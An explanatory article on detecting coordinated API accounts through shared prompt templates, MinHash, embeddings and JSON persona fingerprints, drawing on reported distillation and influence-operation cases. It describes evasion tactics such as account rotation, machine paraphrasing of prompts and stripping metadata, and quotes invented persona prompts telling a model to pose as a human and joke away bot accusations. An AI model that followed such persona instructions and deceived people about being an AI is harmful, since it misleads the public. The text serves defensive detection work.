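# Linking Separate API Accounts Through Shared Prompt Templates and Output Clusters

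## What a provider sees and what linking two accounts means

Companies that develop large language models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and get text back. Each customer has an account, which the provider bills and can ban. An operation (the people or organisation acting together behind some activity) can open many accounts and spread its work across them, so that no single account looks unusual and no single ban does much damage. Account linking is the attempt to identify accounts run by the same operation. Providers can compare names, payment cards and IP addresses (the network addresses that requests come from). They can also compare content, because an operation that changes its cards and addresses may keep sending the same instructions.

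Suppose that one account belongs, on paper, to a marketing freelancer in Leeds and another to a software firm in Tallinn. Both are invented. They share no name, card or IP address. The freelancer's account sends the model this system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message:

> You are Dana, 34, a nurse in Leeds. You are fed up with the council but not political. Write five short posts about bus fares. Misspell one word in each. Never sound like a campaign.

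The software firm's account sends this one:

> You are Colin, 58, a retired joiner in Hull. You are fed up with the council but not political. Write five short posts about parking charges. Misspell one word in each. Never sound like a campaign.

Someone wrote a prompt template, a single text with gaps for name, age, job, town and subject, and filled the gaps twice. The fields that describe the invented person form a persona schema. Either prompt alone could come from a novelist, or from a researcher who needs test data for a spam filter. Anyone who saw the two together would suspect a common source, but a provider that checks each request or account separately never compares them.

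According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, the company has screened API traffic for hazardous content since it introduced GPT-5. OpenAI may also hold back a streamed response while it checks further, and no text appears if the request fails. Five posts complaining about bus fares contain nothing hazardous, so they pass. Social platforms also moderate posts one at a time. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection stage that sends only ambiguous posts to large models, because running them on every post is too slow and expensive.

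Checks on whole accounts do little better with Dana and Colin. For certain models, OpenAI sets thresholds for suspicious cybersecurity activity in a customer's traffic, and a customer that exceeds them may temporarily lose access. If the customer tags each end user with a safety identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned. But customers choose these identifiers, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends them without requiring them. An operation would be unlikely to give Dana and Colin the same one. Dividing the work also lowers the amount of suspicious activity in each account.

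Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude, Anthropic's model, to play personas that the studio advertised as human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the company's investigators found more than 4,700 personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The studio used many throwaway accounts. Its system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-play product, and neither the deception nor the charging scheme was visible in any single exchange.

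### What a request carries

The parts of a request are public because developers have to assemble them. The table follows Anthropic's reference for its Messages API and adds the response, which the provider generates. The right-hand column lists what one would expect to recur across accounts run by a single operation.

| Part | What it holds | What would tend to recur |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as a role or a goal | Persona wording, style rules, lists of banned words |
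| Tool definitions | Name, description and input format of each function that the model may call | Nearly everything, since the same program has to answer the calls |
| Messages | The user's text, earlier turns, documents, results from tools | Fixed sentences around changing slots |
| Output format | An optional schema for JSON, a text format for structured data | Field names and their order |
| Metadata and settings | An optional user identifier; limits on length, degree of randomness | Settings, if one script fixes them |
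| Response | The model's text | Subject, length and tone |

Each request also carries a key that Anthropic uses to authenticate the account. The key belongs to one workspace, a subdivision of the customer's organisation. Because the API keeps no memory between calls, developers have to resend the whole conversation each time, as Anthropic explains in *Messages examples*. They also resend the system prompt, so the provider receives an operation's template with every call.

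The provider can compare that text a week later only if it has stored it. Under a zero-data-retention contract, it does not keep the content of requests and responses, so it would have to extract whatever it wants to compare while the request passes through. Anthropic's investigators note that they may see a campaign while its creators are still building it, earlier than a social media site would, but lose sight of it once the content goes live.

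### Why the same text recurs

Automation is the most obvious reason a prompt template stays the same across accounts. Anthropic found an operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts while one script requested fabricated news in fixed batches. A script like that can switch accounts by changing only the API key. The instructions are stored elsewhere in the code, and the operator has little reason to edit them.

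Operations also need consistent output. A program that publishes articles automatically needs the same fields every time, and a team of writers needs to push one message. Anthropic's investigators saw doctrine files, which set out the message, reused almost word for word over hundreds of sessions. They add that with this central setup, the people producing content never needed to coordinate with or even know one another.

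Cost is a weaker explanation for reusing a prompt across accounts. Providers offer caching, which gives developers a discount when the opening text of a prompt stays the same. Anthropic lets developers mark blocks for caching for five minutes or an hour, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, quotes a comparable OpenAI setting. But caching is a reason to keep a prompt constant within one account. An operation more likely reuses the prompt in its next account because writing and testing a good one is work it would rather do once.

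### From accounts to operations in four steps

Linking accounts closely resembles entity resolution, the database problem of deciding which records refer to the same person or firm when no common identifier exists. *A Robust and Efficient Pipeline for Enterprise-Level Large-Scale Entity Resolution* (Kannangara, Abrahamyan et al., 2025) describes a system that does this at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Its stages apply to accounts with little change.

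The first step is to extract features, the properties used to compare accounts. A bank uses names, addresses and dates of birth. A model provider would have to reduce an account's thousands of requests to a short summary, perhaps its distinct system prompts with the variable parts blanked out, the names of its tools, and a numerical summary of its responses. The freelancer's and the software firm's system prompts would be identical once the variable parts were blanked out.

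Next the system finds candidate pairs. Among *n* accounts there are (*n*² − *n*)/2 pairs, or about 500 billion for a million accounts, which is too many to examine carefully. A method called blocking, which takes little compute, picks out the pairs worth a closer look. In the simplest version, which *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) calls traditional blocking, two records land in the same block only if they agree on every chosen field. *SC-Block* (2023) presents a more flexible method, which places records in a numerical space and takes near neighbours as candidates. The paper compares candidate sets large enough to keep 99.5 per cent of the true matches. That demanding standard is sensible because a pair that blocking drops is never scored, and the two accounts can then be joined only by links through a third account.

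Kannangara and colleagues also ignore very large blocks to save computing time, and found a limit of 1,000 records effective for customer profiles. A value shared by so many records is also poor evidence that any two of them match. Two people named Smith, for example, are probably different people. The equivalent among prompts would be the standard text of a popular coding tool.

For each candidate pair, the bank's system then computes a similarity for each attribute and passes the results to a classifier, trained on labelled examples, which estimates the probability of a match. Pairs above a threshold count as matches. In the usual formulation, used for instance in *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping* (2026), the method judges every pair independently, so its results can contradict one another. For example, account A may match B and B may match C, while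 A and C fall just below the threshold.

The last step, grouping, has to resolve such cases. It treats accounts as points in a network and matches as lines between them, and can group A with C because both connect to B. This recovers related accounts that scoring missed, but one false match can add an unrelated account to the group.

The comparison with banking is imperfect because most bank customers are not trying to avoid being matched, whereas an operation may reword its prompts to avoid it. A provider may also have few confirmed operations on which to train a classifier.

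### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Comparing runs of words catches verbatim copying. A system can use embeddings to catch texts that have similar meanings but different wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

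Let Dana's posts have the embedding (4, 3), Colin's posts (3, 4), and a third customer's cake recipe (−3, 4). Each is an arrow from the origin. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂) / (length of *u* × length of *v*)

For Dana and Colin, the top line is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24. Both arrows have length √(16 + 9) = 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For Dana and the recipe, the top line is 4×(−3) + 3×4 = 0, so the similarity is also 0. A similarity of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The arrows' lengths don't affect the similarity, so (8, 6) has a similarity of exactly 1 with (4, 3).

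An output cluster is a group of responses whose embeddings lie close together. Dana's and Colin's posts would probably fall into one, but so might the posts of a real nurse who asked a model for help with an angry message about bus fares. Posts can be close in meaning just because they share a subject, so closeness isn't evidence of common authorship until something rules out that explanation.

### Counting the mistakes

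A linking system can wrongly treat unrelated customers' accounts as one operation (a false merge), which may cause an innocent customer to lose service. It can also fail to join accounts that belong to one operation (a false split), which leaves part of that operation running.

Suppose a provider has ten accounts, and one operation runs four of them. Ten accounts make 45 pairs, of which six belong together and 39 do not. The system links five pairs, four of them correctly. Precision is the share of its links that are right, here 4/5 or 80 per cent. Recall is the share of true pairs that it found, 4/6 or about 67 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of unrelated pairs that it wrongly linked, 1/39 or about 2.6 per cent. One link in five is wrong despite the low false-alarm rate, and the gap between these two figures widens as the ratio of unrelated to related pairs grows.

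Unlike these figures, AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. In the example there are 6 × 39 = 234 such comparisons. If the true pair scores higher in 220 of them, the AUC is 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A high AUC means that true pairs usually score higher than unrelated ones, but a provider cannot work out from it where to set the threshold or how many of the resulting links will be right.

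### Same template, same operation, abuse

Linking two accounts raises three separate questions that are easy to confuse: whether the accounts share a template, whether one operation runs them, and whether that operation is abusive. In practice, two accounts can share a template without being run by the same operation, and one operation can run both without being abusive.

Two strangers can share a template because they copied a persona prompt from the same tutorial. Anthropic's report describes unconnected hacking groups that used publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which supply much of the same scaffolding to anyone who downloads them. Although all of these groups were abusive, treating them as one operation would have been a false merge. Conversely, template matching alone might well have separated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data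 and demanding ransom, because they had their own tools and workflows. The investigators concluded from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to one overall operation.

A single operation behind several accounts does not imply abuse either. A company with five subsidiaries may run one customer-service prompt through five accounts. The wording of a template can also fail to distinguish abuse from legitimate work. In Kenya, one actor used the same template, word for word, for political posts posing as grassroots opinion and for the marketing of retail brands. The retail work included a promotion disguised as spontaneous tweets, but a brand that labels its advertising honestly could use much the same instructions. The evidence of abuse has to come from what the operation does with the text and whom it deceives.

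Published cases offer little evidence about which signals work, because providers usually disclose what investigators found but seldom which signal linked the accounts. Anthropic attributes the discovery of the Bangladeshi network to "internal investigations" and that of a Malaysian election-manipulation platform to "internal detections". The Kenya inquiry began with a tip from OpenAI. Anthropic often adds that it has built detections around an operation's "behavioral signatures", without listing what they contain. It does name a shared deployment identifier in the case of a French advertising agency's network of roughly 70 fake news sites, but that identifier tied websites to one account, not accounts to each other. For relays, which are services that resell model access through pools of accounts, it mentions metadata and "signals of irregular activity", and says that it tries to attribute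 the accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one.

This reticence is understandable, since naming a signal tells operators what to change. But it also means that when a published case mentions a shared template, investigators may have noticed it only after other evidence had linked the accounts.

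## The repeated data-analyst prompt: matching reworded templates

In one case, the provider published an example of the recurring text. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they were using the exchanges for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic objected because the companies had broken its terms of service, and because it does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

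The totals work out at roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer-service bot could exceed in a day. The prompts looked ordinary too. Anthropic's example begins:

> You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge.

The remaining 22 words are a request for insights drawn from real data, with the reasoning shown in full, rather than summaries or charts. A hospital or a bank might send a similar prompt, but Anthropic says variations of this one arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. The published text only approximates the real prompts, and Anthropic does not attribute it to any one of the three companies. Anthropic also published none of the variations, so outsiders cannot measure how much wording they shared.

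### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence". The evidence it lists is correlated IP addresses, request metadata (the data sent with a request, apart from the prompt text), indicators from the infrastructure behind the requests, and in some cases reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It does not list repeated prompts, which it treats as a hallmark of distillation, so they are better evidence of what the accounts were doing than of who ran them.

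DeepSeek's accounts are the clearest example of linking accounts to one another. They sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, or spreading requests across accounts to get more of them through and avoid detection. Its investigators then used metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. But DeepSeek was responsible for only about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 per cent of the total, and Anthropic does not mention shared payment methods or coordinated timing in the other two campaigns.

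Moonshot's campaign involved more than 3.4 million exchanges and used hundreds of accounts of different types, which reached Claude by several routes. This variety made it harder to recognise as a single campaign. Anthropic identified the company from metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax, which accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, from metadata and infrastructure, then checked the campaign's timing against the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A simultaneous switch could help to link accounts, although many honest customers also change models when a new one comes out.

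A provider that had only the prompts could have suspected a common source but not identified it. The prompts might still have helped earlier, in choosing which accounts to examine more closely, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it used them this way. It says it has built "behavioral fingerprinting" systems and tools for finding coordinated accounts, but doesn't explain how they work. The analysis below applies standard methods for finding near-duplicate text to the printed prompt, and Anthropic's systems may differ.

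### Exact copies and masked slots

Two copies of a prompt can differ in ways that have nothing to do with its content. One script adds a double space, and another turns straight quotation marks into curly ones. An operator may also insert invisible characters on purpose. The matching program therefore normalises the text first: it changes everything to lower case, reduces each run of spaces to one, and removes punctuation and invisible characters. The opening of the printed prompt becomes

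`you are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge`

The next problem is the slots. Anthropic's example has none, but a prompt that goes out tens of thousands of times presumably comes with a different task each time. Imagine that one account adds the line "Analyse the attached table of 4,812 hospital admissions for 2023 and return 5 findings", while another adds "Analyse the attached table of 960 car sales for 2021 and return 8 findings". Masking replaces the variable parts with markers, and both lines become

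`analyse the attached table of [number] [text] for [number] and return [number] findings`

Simple rules can find numbers, dates, email addresses and web links, but not slots filled with ordinary words such as "hospital admissions". To find those, the program has to line up many similar prompts and find where the wording varies. Software engineers do the same when they sort millions of server log messages into a few hundred types. If the program masks too many words, it may end up with "you are [text] write [text]", which would match a large share of all system prompts.

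The program then computes a hash of the masked text. A hash is a number of fixed size, however long the text is. The same text always gives the same hash, and different texts almost never share one. The provider keeps a table that lists the accounts that have sent prompts with each hash. When a new prompt arrives, a single lookup finds every account that has used the same template, even if the table covers many millions of prompts.

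Hashes are also convenient for comparing notes. Anthropic says that it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It doesn't list them, but the hash of a masked template would be a natural candidate, because two companies can compare hashes without showing each other any customer's prompt. (The protection is limited, since anyone who guesses the text can hash the guess and confirm it.)

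Exact hashing can't match reworded templates because even a small wording change, such as replacing "an expert" with "a senior", produces an unrelated hash.

### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

To measure partial overlap, the program cuts each text into shingles, which are short runs of consecutive words. The 13 words of the printed opening give 11 three-word shingles, from "you are an" and "are an expert" to "deep domain knowledge". The Jaccard similarity of two texts, *J*, is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either text.

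Three invented prompts show how this behaves. The light rewording changes two words of the printed opening:

> You are a senior data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge.

The paraphrase keeps the meaning and almost none of the words:

> Act as a seasoned analytics professional who pairs rigorous statistics with real subject expertise.

The last one comes from an insurer that has never seen the template:

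> You are an experienced data analyst with deep knowledge of insurance claims.

The printed opening and the light rewording have 11 shingles each. Swapping "an expert" for "a senior" changes the four that contain either word and leaves the other seven in common, so there are 11 + 11 − 7 = 15 distinct shingles, and *J* = 7/15, or about 0.47. The table gives the similarity of all three invented prompts to the printed opening, for shingles of different lengths.

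| Prompt compared with the printed opening | Single words | Three-word shingles | Five-word shingles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rewording | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Paraphrase | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurer's prompt | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0 |

Matching on single words works badly, because the insurer's prompt shares 8 of 17 words with the printed opening simply by being in English and about data analysis. Longer shingles remove most of this chance overlap, but a small edit then removes more of the overlap in a real match. The only three-word shingle the insurer's prompt shares is "you are an", which begins many system prompts, so a program should give it much less weight than "combining statistical rigor".

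Similarity also depends on the prompt's length. The full printed prompt has 35 words, counting "data-driven" as one, and therefore 33 three-word shingles. The same two-word edit still changes only four of them, so *J* = 29/37, or about 0.78. In a 200-word prompt, *J* would be 0.96. To stay below a given similarity, operators have to make more changes to a long template than to a short one.

### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

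Computing *J* for every pair of prompts would take too long. MinHash, which Andrei Broder devised in the 1990s to find near-duplicate web pages, replaces each prompt's set of shingles with a short list of numbers.

To see why it works, suppose we write the 15 distinct shingles found in the printed opening or the light rewording on cards and shuffle them. We assign each prompt the first card from the top that carries one of its shingles. If the top card is one of the seven shared shingles, both prompts get it. If it belongs to only one prompt, the other prompt gets a different card. Every card is equally likely to be on top, so the two prompts get the same card with probability 7/15, which is their Jaccard similarity.

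Instead of shuffling, a computer puts every shingle through a hash function and keeps the smallest output, which corresponds to the first card. Comparing one such number per prompt gives little information, so the program repeats the hashing with, say, 100 different hash functions. The resulting list is the prompt's signature, which has 100 numbers regardless of the prompt's length. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates *J*. For the printed opening and the light rewording, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.47 × 0.53 / 100), or about 0.05.

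Signatures make each comparison faster but don't reduce the number of pairs to compare. Locality-sensitive hashing does. The program divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers, for example 20 bands of five. For each band, it puts the prompt in a bucket labelled with that band's numbers. Two prompts become a candidate pair if they share at least one bucket, which means all the numbers match in at least one band.

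The probability of this follows in a few steps. The two signatures agree at any one position with probability *J*, and at all *r* positions in a band with probability *J*ʳ. A given band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − *J*ʳ. All *b* bands fail with probability (1 − *J*ʳ)ᵇ, so the chance that at least one matches is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *J*ʳ)ᵇ

With *r* = 5 and *b* = 20, a pair at *J* = 0.8 has a probability of 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 of matching in any one band. It misses all 20 with probability 0.67²⁰ ≈ 0.0004, and so becomes a candidate with probability 0.9996. The same 100 numbers give very different results when the program divides them differently:

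| Jaccard similarity | 50 bands of 2 | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | above 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | above 0.9999 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.00006 |

Fifty bands of two let through nearly all pairs at 0.3, which is too many to be a useful filter. Ten bands of ten miss almost a third of the pairs at 0.8. With 20 bands of five, the probability rises steeply around *J* = 0.55, so most close copies get through and most loosely similar pairs do not. Banding is a form of blocking, and the program still computes the actual similarity of each candidate pair and discards the weak ones. A stray candidate at 0.3 therefore takes some computing time but need not harm any customer. Missing a pair is more serious because the program never scores it.

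Whether the program matches the data-analyst prompt with its light rewording depends heavily on how much text the provider compares. If the provider compares only the opening sentence, *J* is 0.47 and the program would propose the pair about 36 per cent of the time. If it compares all 35 words, *J* is 0.78 and the program would propose the pair more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Repetition improves the odds further. If two accounts send many variations, the program needs to catch only one pair to connect them. If the chances were independent, ten pairs with a 36 per cent chance each would give at least one candidate about 99 per cent of the time. They aren't quite independent, since variations of one template share many shingles, but an operation that sends tens of thousands of variations still gives the provider many chances.

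### Paraphrases and prompt embeddings

The paraphrase shares no three-word run with the printed opening, so *J* and *P* are both 0, and no division into bands will find it. Paraphrases like this are easy to produce, because an operator can ask a language model for a hundred of them. The need for consistent output holds operators back, since every new wording may change the answers a little. Someone collecting training data might accept that variety or even prefer it.

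The paraphrase and the printed opening would probably have similar embeddings, because they mean nearly the same thing. Embeddings can also help match a translated template to the original if the embedding model handles both languages. They are less necessary when an operator only reorders the sentences, because most shingles lie within a single sentence and reordering leaves them unchanged.

The insurer's prompt would probably be close to the printed opening too, because it also specifies a data analyst who knows the subject, as do the prompts of many unrelated companies. Three-word shingles ranked the two prompts in the wrong order, scoring the insurer's at 0.05 and the paraphrase at 0. Embeddings might well rank them correctly, but a threshold loose enough to catch the paraphrase would probably also admit the insurer's prompt and many others like it.

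Embeddings can also miss small differences that matter. One prompt may forbid the model to admit that it is an AI while another requires it to say so. Because the two prompts share a subject and most of their words, many embedding models would place them close together. The embedding of a 2,000-word prompt also mostly reflects its general subject, so one strange sentence hardly changes it. Yet a sentence like that appearing in two accounts is about the best evidence of copying that a prompt can contain, and shingles would preserve it.

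A provider could reasonably use embeddings to propose pairs, but it would need something else to confirm them.

The provider could compare the structure of two prompts. The printed prompt gives a role, a goal, a list of things to avoid and a demand for complete reasoning, in that order, and a machine paraphrase will often keep the order. The provider could embed each sentence separately and check whether the two prompts have similar sentences in the same order. The insurer's prompt would match on the role and probably on nothing after it. This check would not help against an operator who knew about it and also asked for the order to be changed.

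The other option is to check the account records. If the paraphrase comes from an account that shares a payment card with a known member of the campaign, and the insurer's prompt comes from an account an insurer has held for three years, an analyst hardly needs the wording to tell them apart. Researchers have also tried testing the traffic of many accounts together, which does not depend on any single pair of prompts.

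### Alibaba's fixed prompt

By its own count, Anthropic had caught distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies by September 2026. The largest it had measured came from operators affiliated with Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. To collect Claude's written reasoning as training data, their software added one fixed prompt to every request. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

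A fixed prompt should be easier to match than a reworded one because an exact hash is enough, but the program has to hash the right piece of text. Suppose the fixed prompt contributes 60 shingles to each request, and the task it accompanies contributes another 1,000, different every time. Two requests then share 60 shingles out of 2,060, so *J* is about 0.03. With 20 bands of five, the program would propose the pair less than once in a million tries. Comparing whole requests would therefore miss the fixed prompt, even though it is identical in every request. If the program hashes each field or paragraph separately, the fixed prompt produces the same hash every time, and counting the hashes reveals it.

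Alibaba's accounts also show why a provider might want to use content as a signal. According to Anthropic, one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used home internet connections as proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. If Alibaba left the fixed prompt unchanged, it would have been visible in both pools, but Anthropic does not say whether this happened or how it found the replacement accounts. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese technology company, because different organisations often use the same relays. In such a pool, payment and network data would tend to identify the relay, while the prompts might help distinguish its customers.

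According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic sent two US senators a letter on 10 June that attributed to Alibaba 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report covers a later and longer period with five times as many exchanges, yet its account figures are much lower. The letter's total may include every account used during the campaign, even those already banned, whereas the September figures give the number of accounts active at the peak and the size of one pool. Anthropic does not explain the difference. Any total also depends on the rule for deciding which accounts belong to the campaign, since a looser rule gives a higher number.

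### Zhipu's 273 accounts and the limits of volume

The campaign by Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, was much smaller. It rotated through 273 accounts over ten days to reach Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to the company over ten days in June, and counted 770,609 exchanges passing through one stage of the pipeline in that period. Zhipu also used Claude for other jobs, such as scoring training data and writing tasks.

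Anthropic's figures for four of the campaigns allow a rough comparison of activity per account. The last column is an average calculated by division. It treats Zhipu's two ten-day periods as the same period and hides any differences between busy and idle accounts.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | about 860 |
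| Zhipu, one stage of its pipeline | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |

A limit on requests per account might have slowed Alibaba, but it would not have slowed Moonshot, whose accounts averaged fewer requests than a single programmer might send in a morning.

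Template matching would have had trouble with Moonshot too. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges. The users wrote those requests on whatever subjects they liked, so there was no reason for the requests to share a template. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations and coding sessions, which would have varied just as much. Prompt matching works best against operations that write their own prompts, as Alibaba did with its fixed text and as the senders of the data-analyst prompt apparently did.

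In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI recommended combining several kinds of evidence. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises companies to detect anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and services that combine several APIs. The agencies warn that the China-based companies spread their requests over several providers so that no provider sees all of them. A template that looks rare at one provider might therefore be common across all providers.

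Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists indicators from the advisory, including round-the-clock use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. It also notes that operators strip identifying information from their requests. Anthropic relied heavily on metadata in February. If operators learn to remove it, the wording of the prompts will matter more, although a careful operator could change that as well.

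### October's defences and the companies' replies

Anthropic has since put much of its effort into blocking the requests themselves. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), the company says early evidence suggests a fall of around 90 to 99 per cent in the data distillers harvest. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three lines of defence: controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and penalties for persistent offenders (bans, usage caps and charges).

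Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, and CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* adds that some bans came within two hours. The company estimates that relays now control hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts. At that scale, banning a single account achieves little unless the ban comes quickly or related accounts are banned too.

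The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, gives a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. CNN Chile describes this as the share of cases in which the filters may block a legitimate request. The rate does not measure how often Anthropic wrongly joins two customers' accounts, so it does not show that such errors are rare. The fall of 90 to 99 per cent is also Anthropic's own measurement, and it can cover only the extraction that Anthropic recognises. The company said it expected a continuing game of cat and mouse, and admitted that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

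The accused companies have said little. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in June, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from their newspaper, the Chinese state-run Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. He called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime too, saying the company had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

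Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic says so too. Neither that point nor his view of Anthropic's motives is evidence about whether the company linked the right accounts. The US agencies support the broader accusation and name DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Z.ai, along with a sixth company, StepFun. But the agencies presumably learned much of what they know about traffic to American models from the companies that run those models, so their agreement is weaker support than an independent examination of the accounts would be.

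## Persona files and fixed output formats in influence operations

The senders of the data-analyst prompt reused their wording. An influence operation, which tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it, may have much less wording to reuse because it writes for several countries in several languages. But the software that posts the model's answers still needs them in a fixed format, often JSON, which labels each piece of data with a field name.

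The software removes the labels before anything reaches Facebook or a news site, so an operator has good reason to vary the posts but little reason to vary the format. Social media companies see only the posts, while the model provider also sees the format.

### A hundred personas and four campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that appeared to sell influence to political clients in several countries. It ran more than 100 bot accounts on Facebook and X, each with its own invented persona and political leaning. Claude wrote replies in the appropriate language and decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. It also wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting images. The bots engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operator was aiming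 for long-term engagement.

Ken Lebedev, Alex Moix and Jacob Klein investigated the case for Anthropic. The Hacker News (2025) quotes their description of a "highly structured JSON-based approach to persona management". This approach let the operators track and update each persona's attributes, past engagement and political themes across many social media accounts. At least four campaigns used the same framework. Some of the material promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, some was about energy security and aimed at Europeans, and some supported politicians in Kenya. Texts on such different subjects would share few shingles, and their embeddings would probably fall into separate clusters, one for each client, even though the persona format would have been the same for all of them.

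The case is less useful as a test of account linking, because the hundred accounts were on social media and Anthropic does not say how many Claude accounts were behind them. Anthropic credits the discovery to classifiers, which check requests and responses for harmful content, and to two methods of analysing conversations in bulk. Clio groups conversations by subject, and hierarchical summarisation summarises single exchanges and then summarises the summaries. These methods mainly analyse what a conversation is about. Anthropic reports the JSON persona format as a finding about how the operation worked, and does not credit it with the discovery. It says it used each case to improve its controls, but does not say whether it built a detection from the format.

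Persona files predate this case. In July 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) published an advisory on Meliorator, a software package for running social media bots. Its control panel had one tab for "souls", the false identities, and another for "thoughts", the actions a bot could carry out. JSON files in the back end controlled the personas. Storing personas in JSON is not unusual, and game studios do it too, so a provider has to recognise a particular operation by the fields it chose. The provider may see only some of those fields, because a program like Meliorator, which combined its persona files with other files when it ran, could send the model just one part.

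### Fingerprinting a persona file

Two invented persona files show how a provider could match the structure when all the values differ. The first describes an Englishwoman:

```
{
  "name": "Maureen Pratt",
  "age": 61,
  "home": {"town": "Dorking", "country": "UK"},
  "politics": "moderate, wary of Brussels",
  "tone": ["dry", "polite"],
  "if_called_bot": "make a joke of it",
  "replies_today": 4
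}
```

The second, from another account, describes an Italian:

```
{
  "age": 27,
  "name": "Luca Ferri",
  "home": {"country": "Italia", "town": "Bari"},
  "replies_today": 11,
  "politics": "moderato, favorevole al nucleare",
  "tone": ["ironico", "caloroso", "breve"],
  "if_called_bot": "rispondi con una battuta"
}
```

The field `if_called_bot` has a real counterpart in the 2025 operation, which, according to The Hacker News, told its bots to respond with humour and sarcasm when other users accused them of being bots.

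Three-word shingles would find next to nothing in common between these files, because a value interrupts nearly every run of field names. A program that understands JSON can do better. It first parses the file, which means reading the text into a tree of fields, with `town` and `country` as branches of `home`. It then replaces each value with its type, so that "Maureen Pratt" becomes "text" and 61 becomes "number". A list of two adjectives and a list of three both become "list of text". Finally, the program sorts the fields alphabetically, since their order has no meaning in JSON. Both files now look like this:

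```
age: number
home:
    country: text
    town: text
if_called_bot: text
name: text
politics: text
replies_today: number
tone: list of text
```

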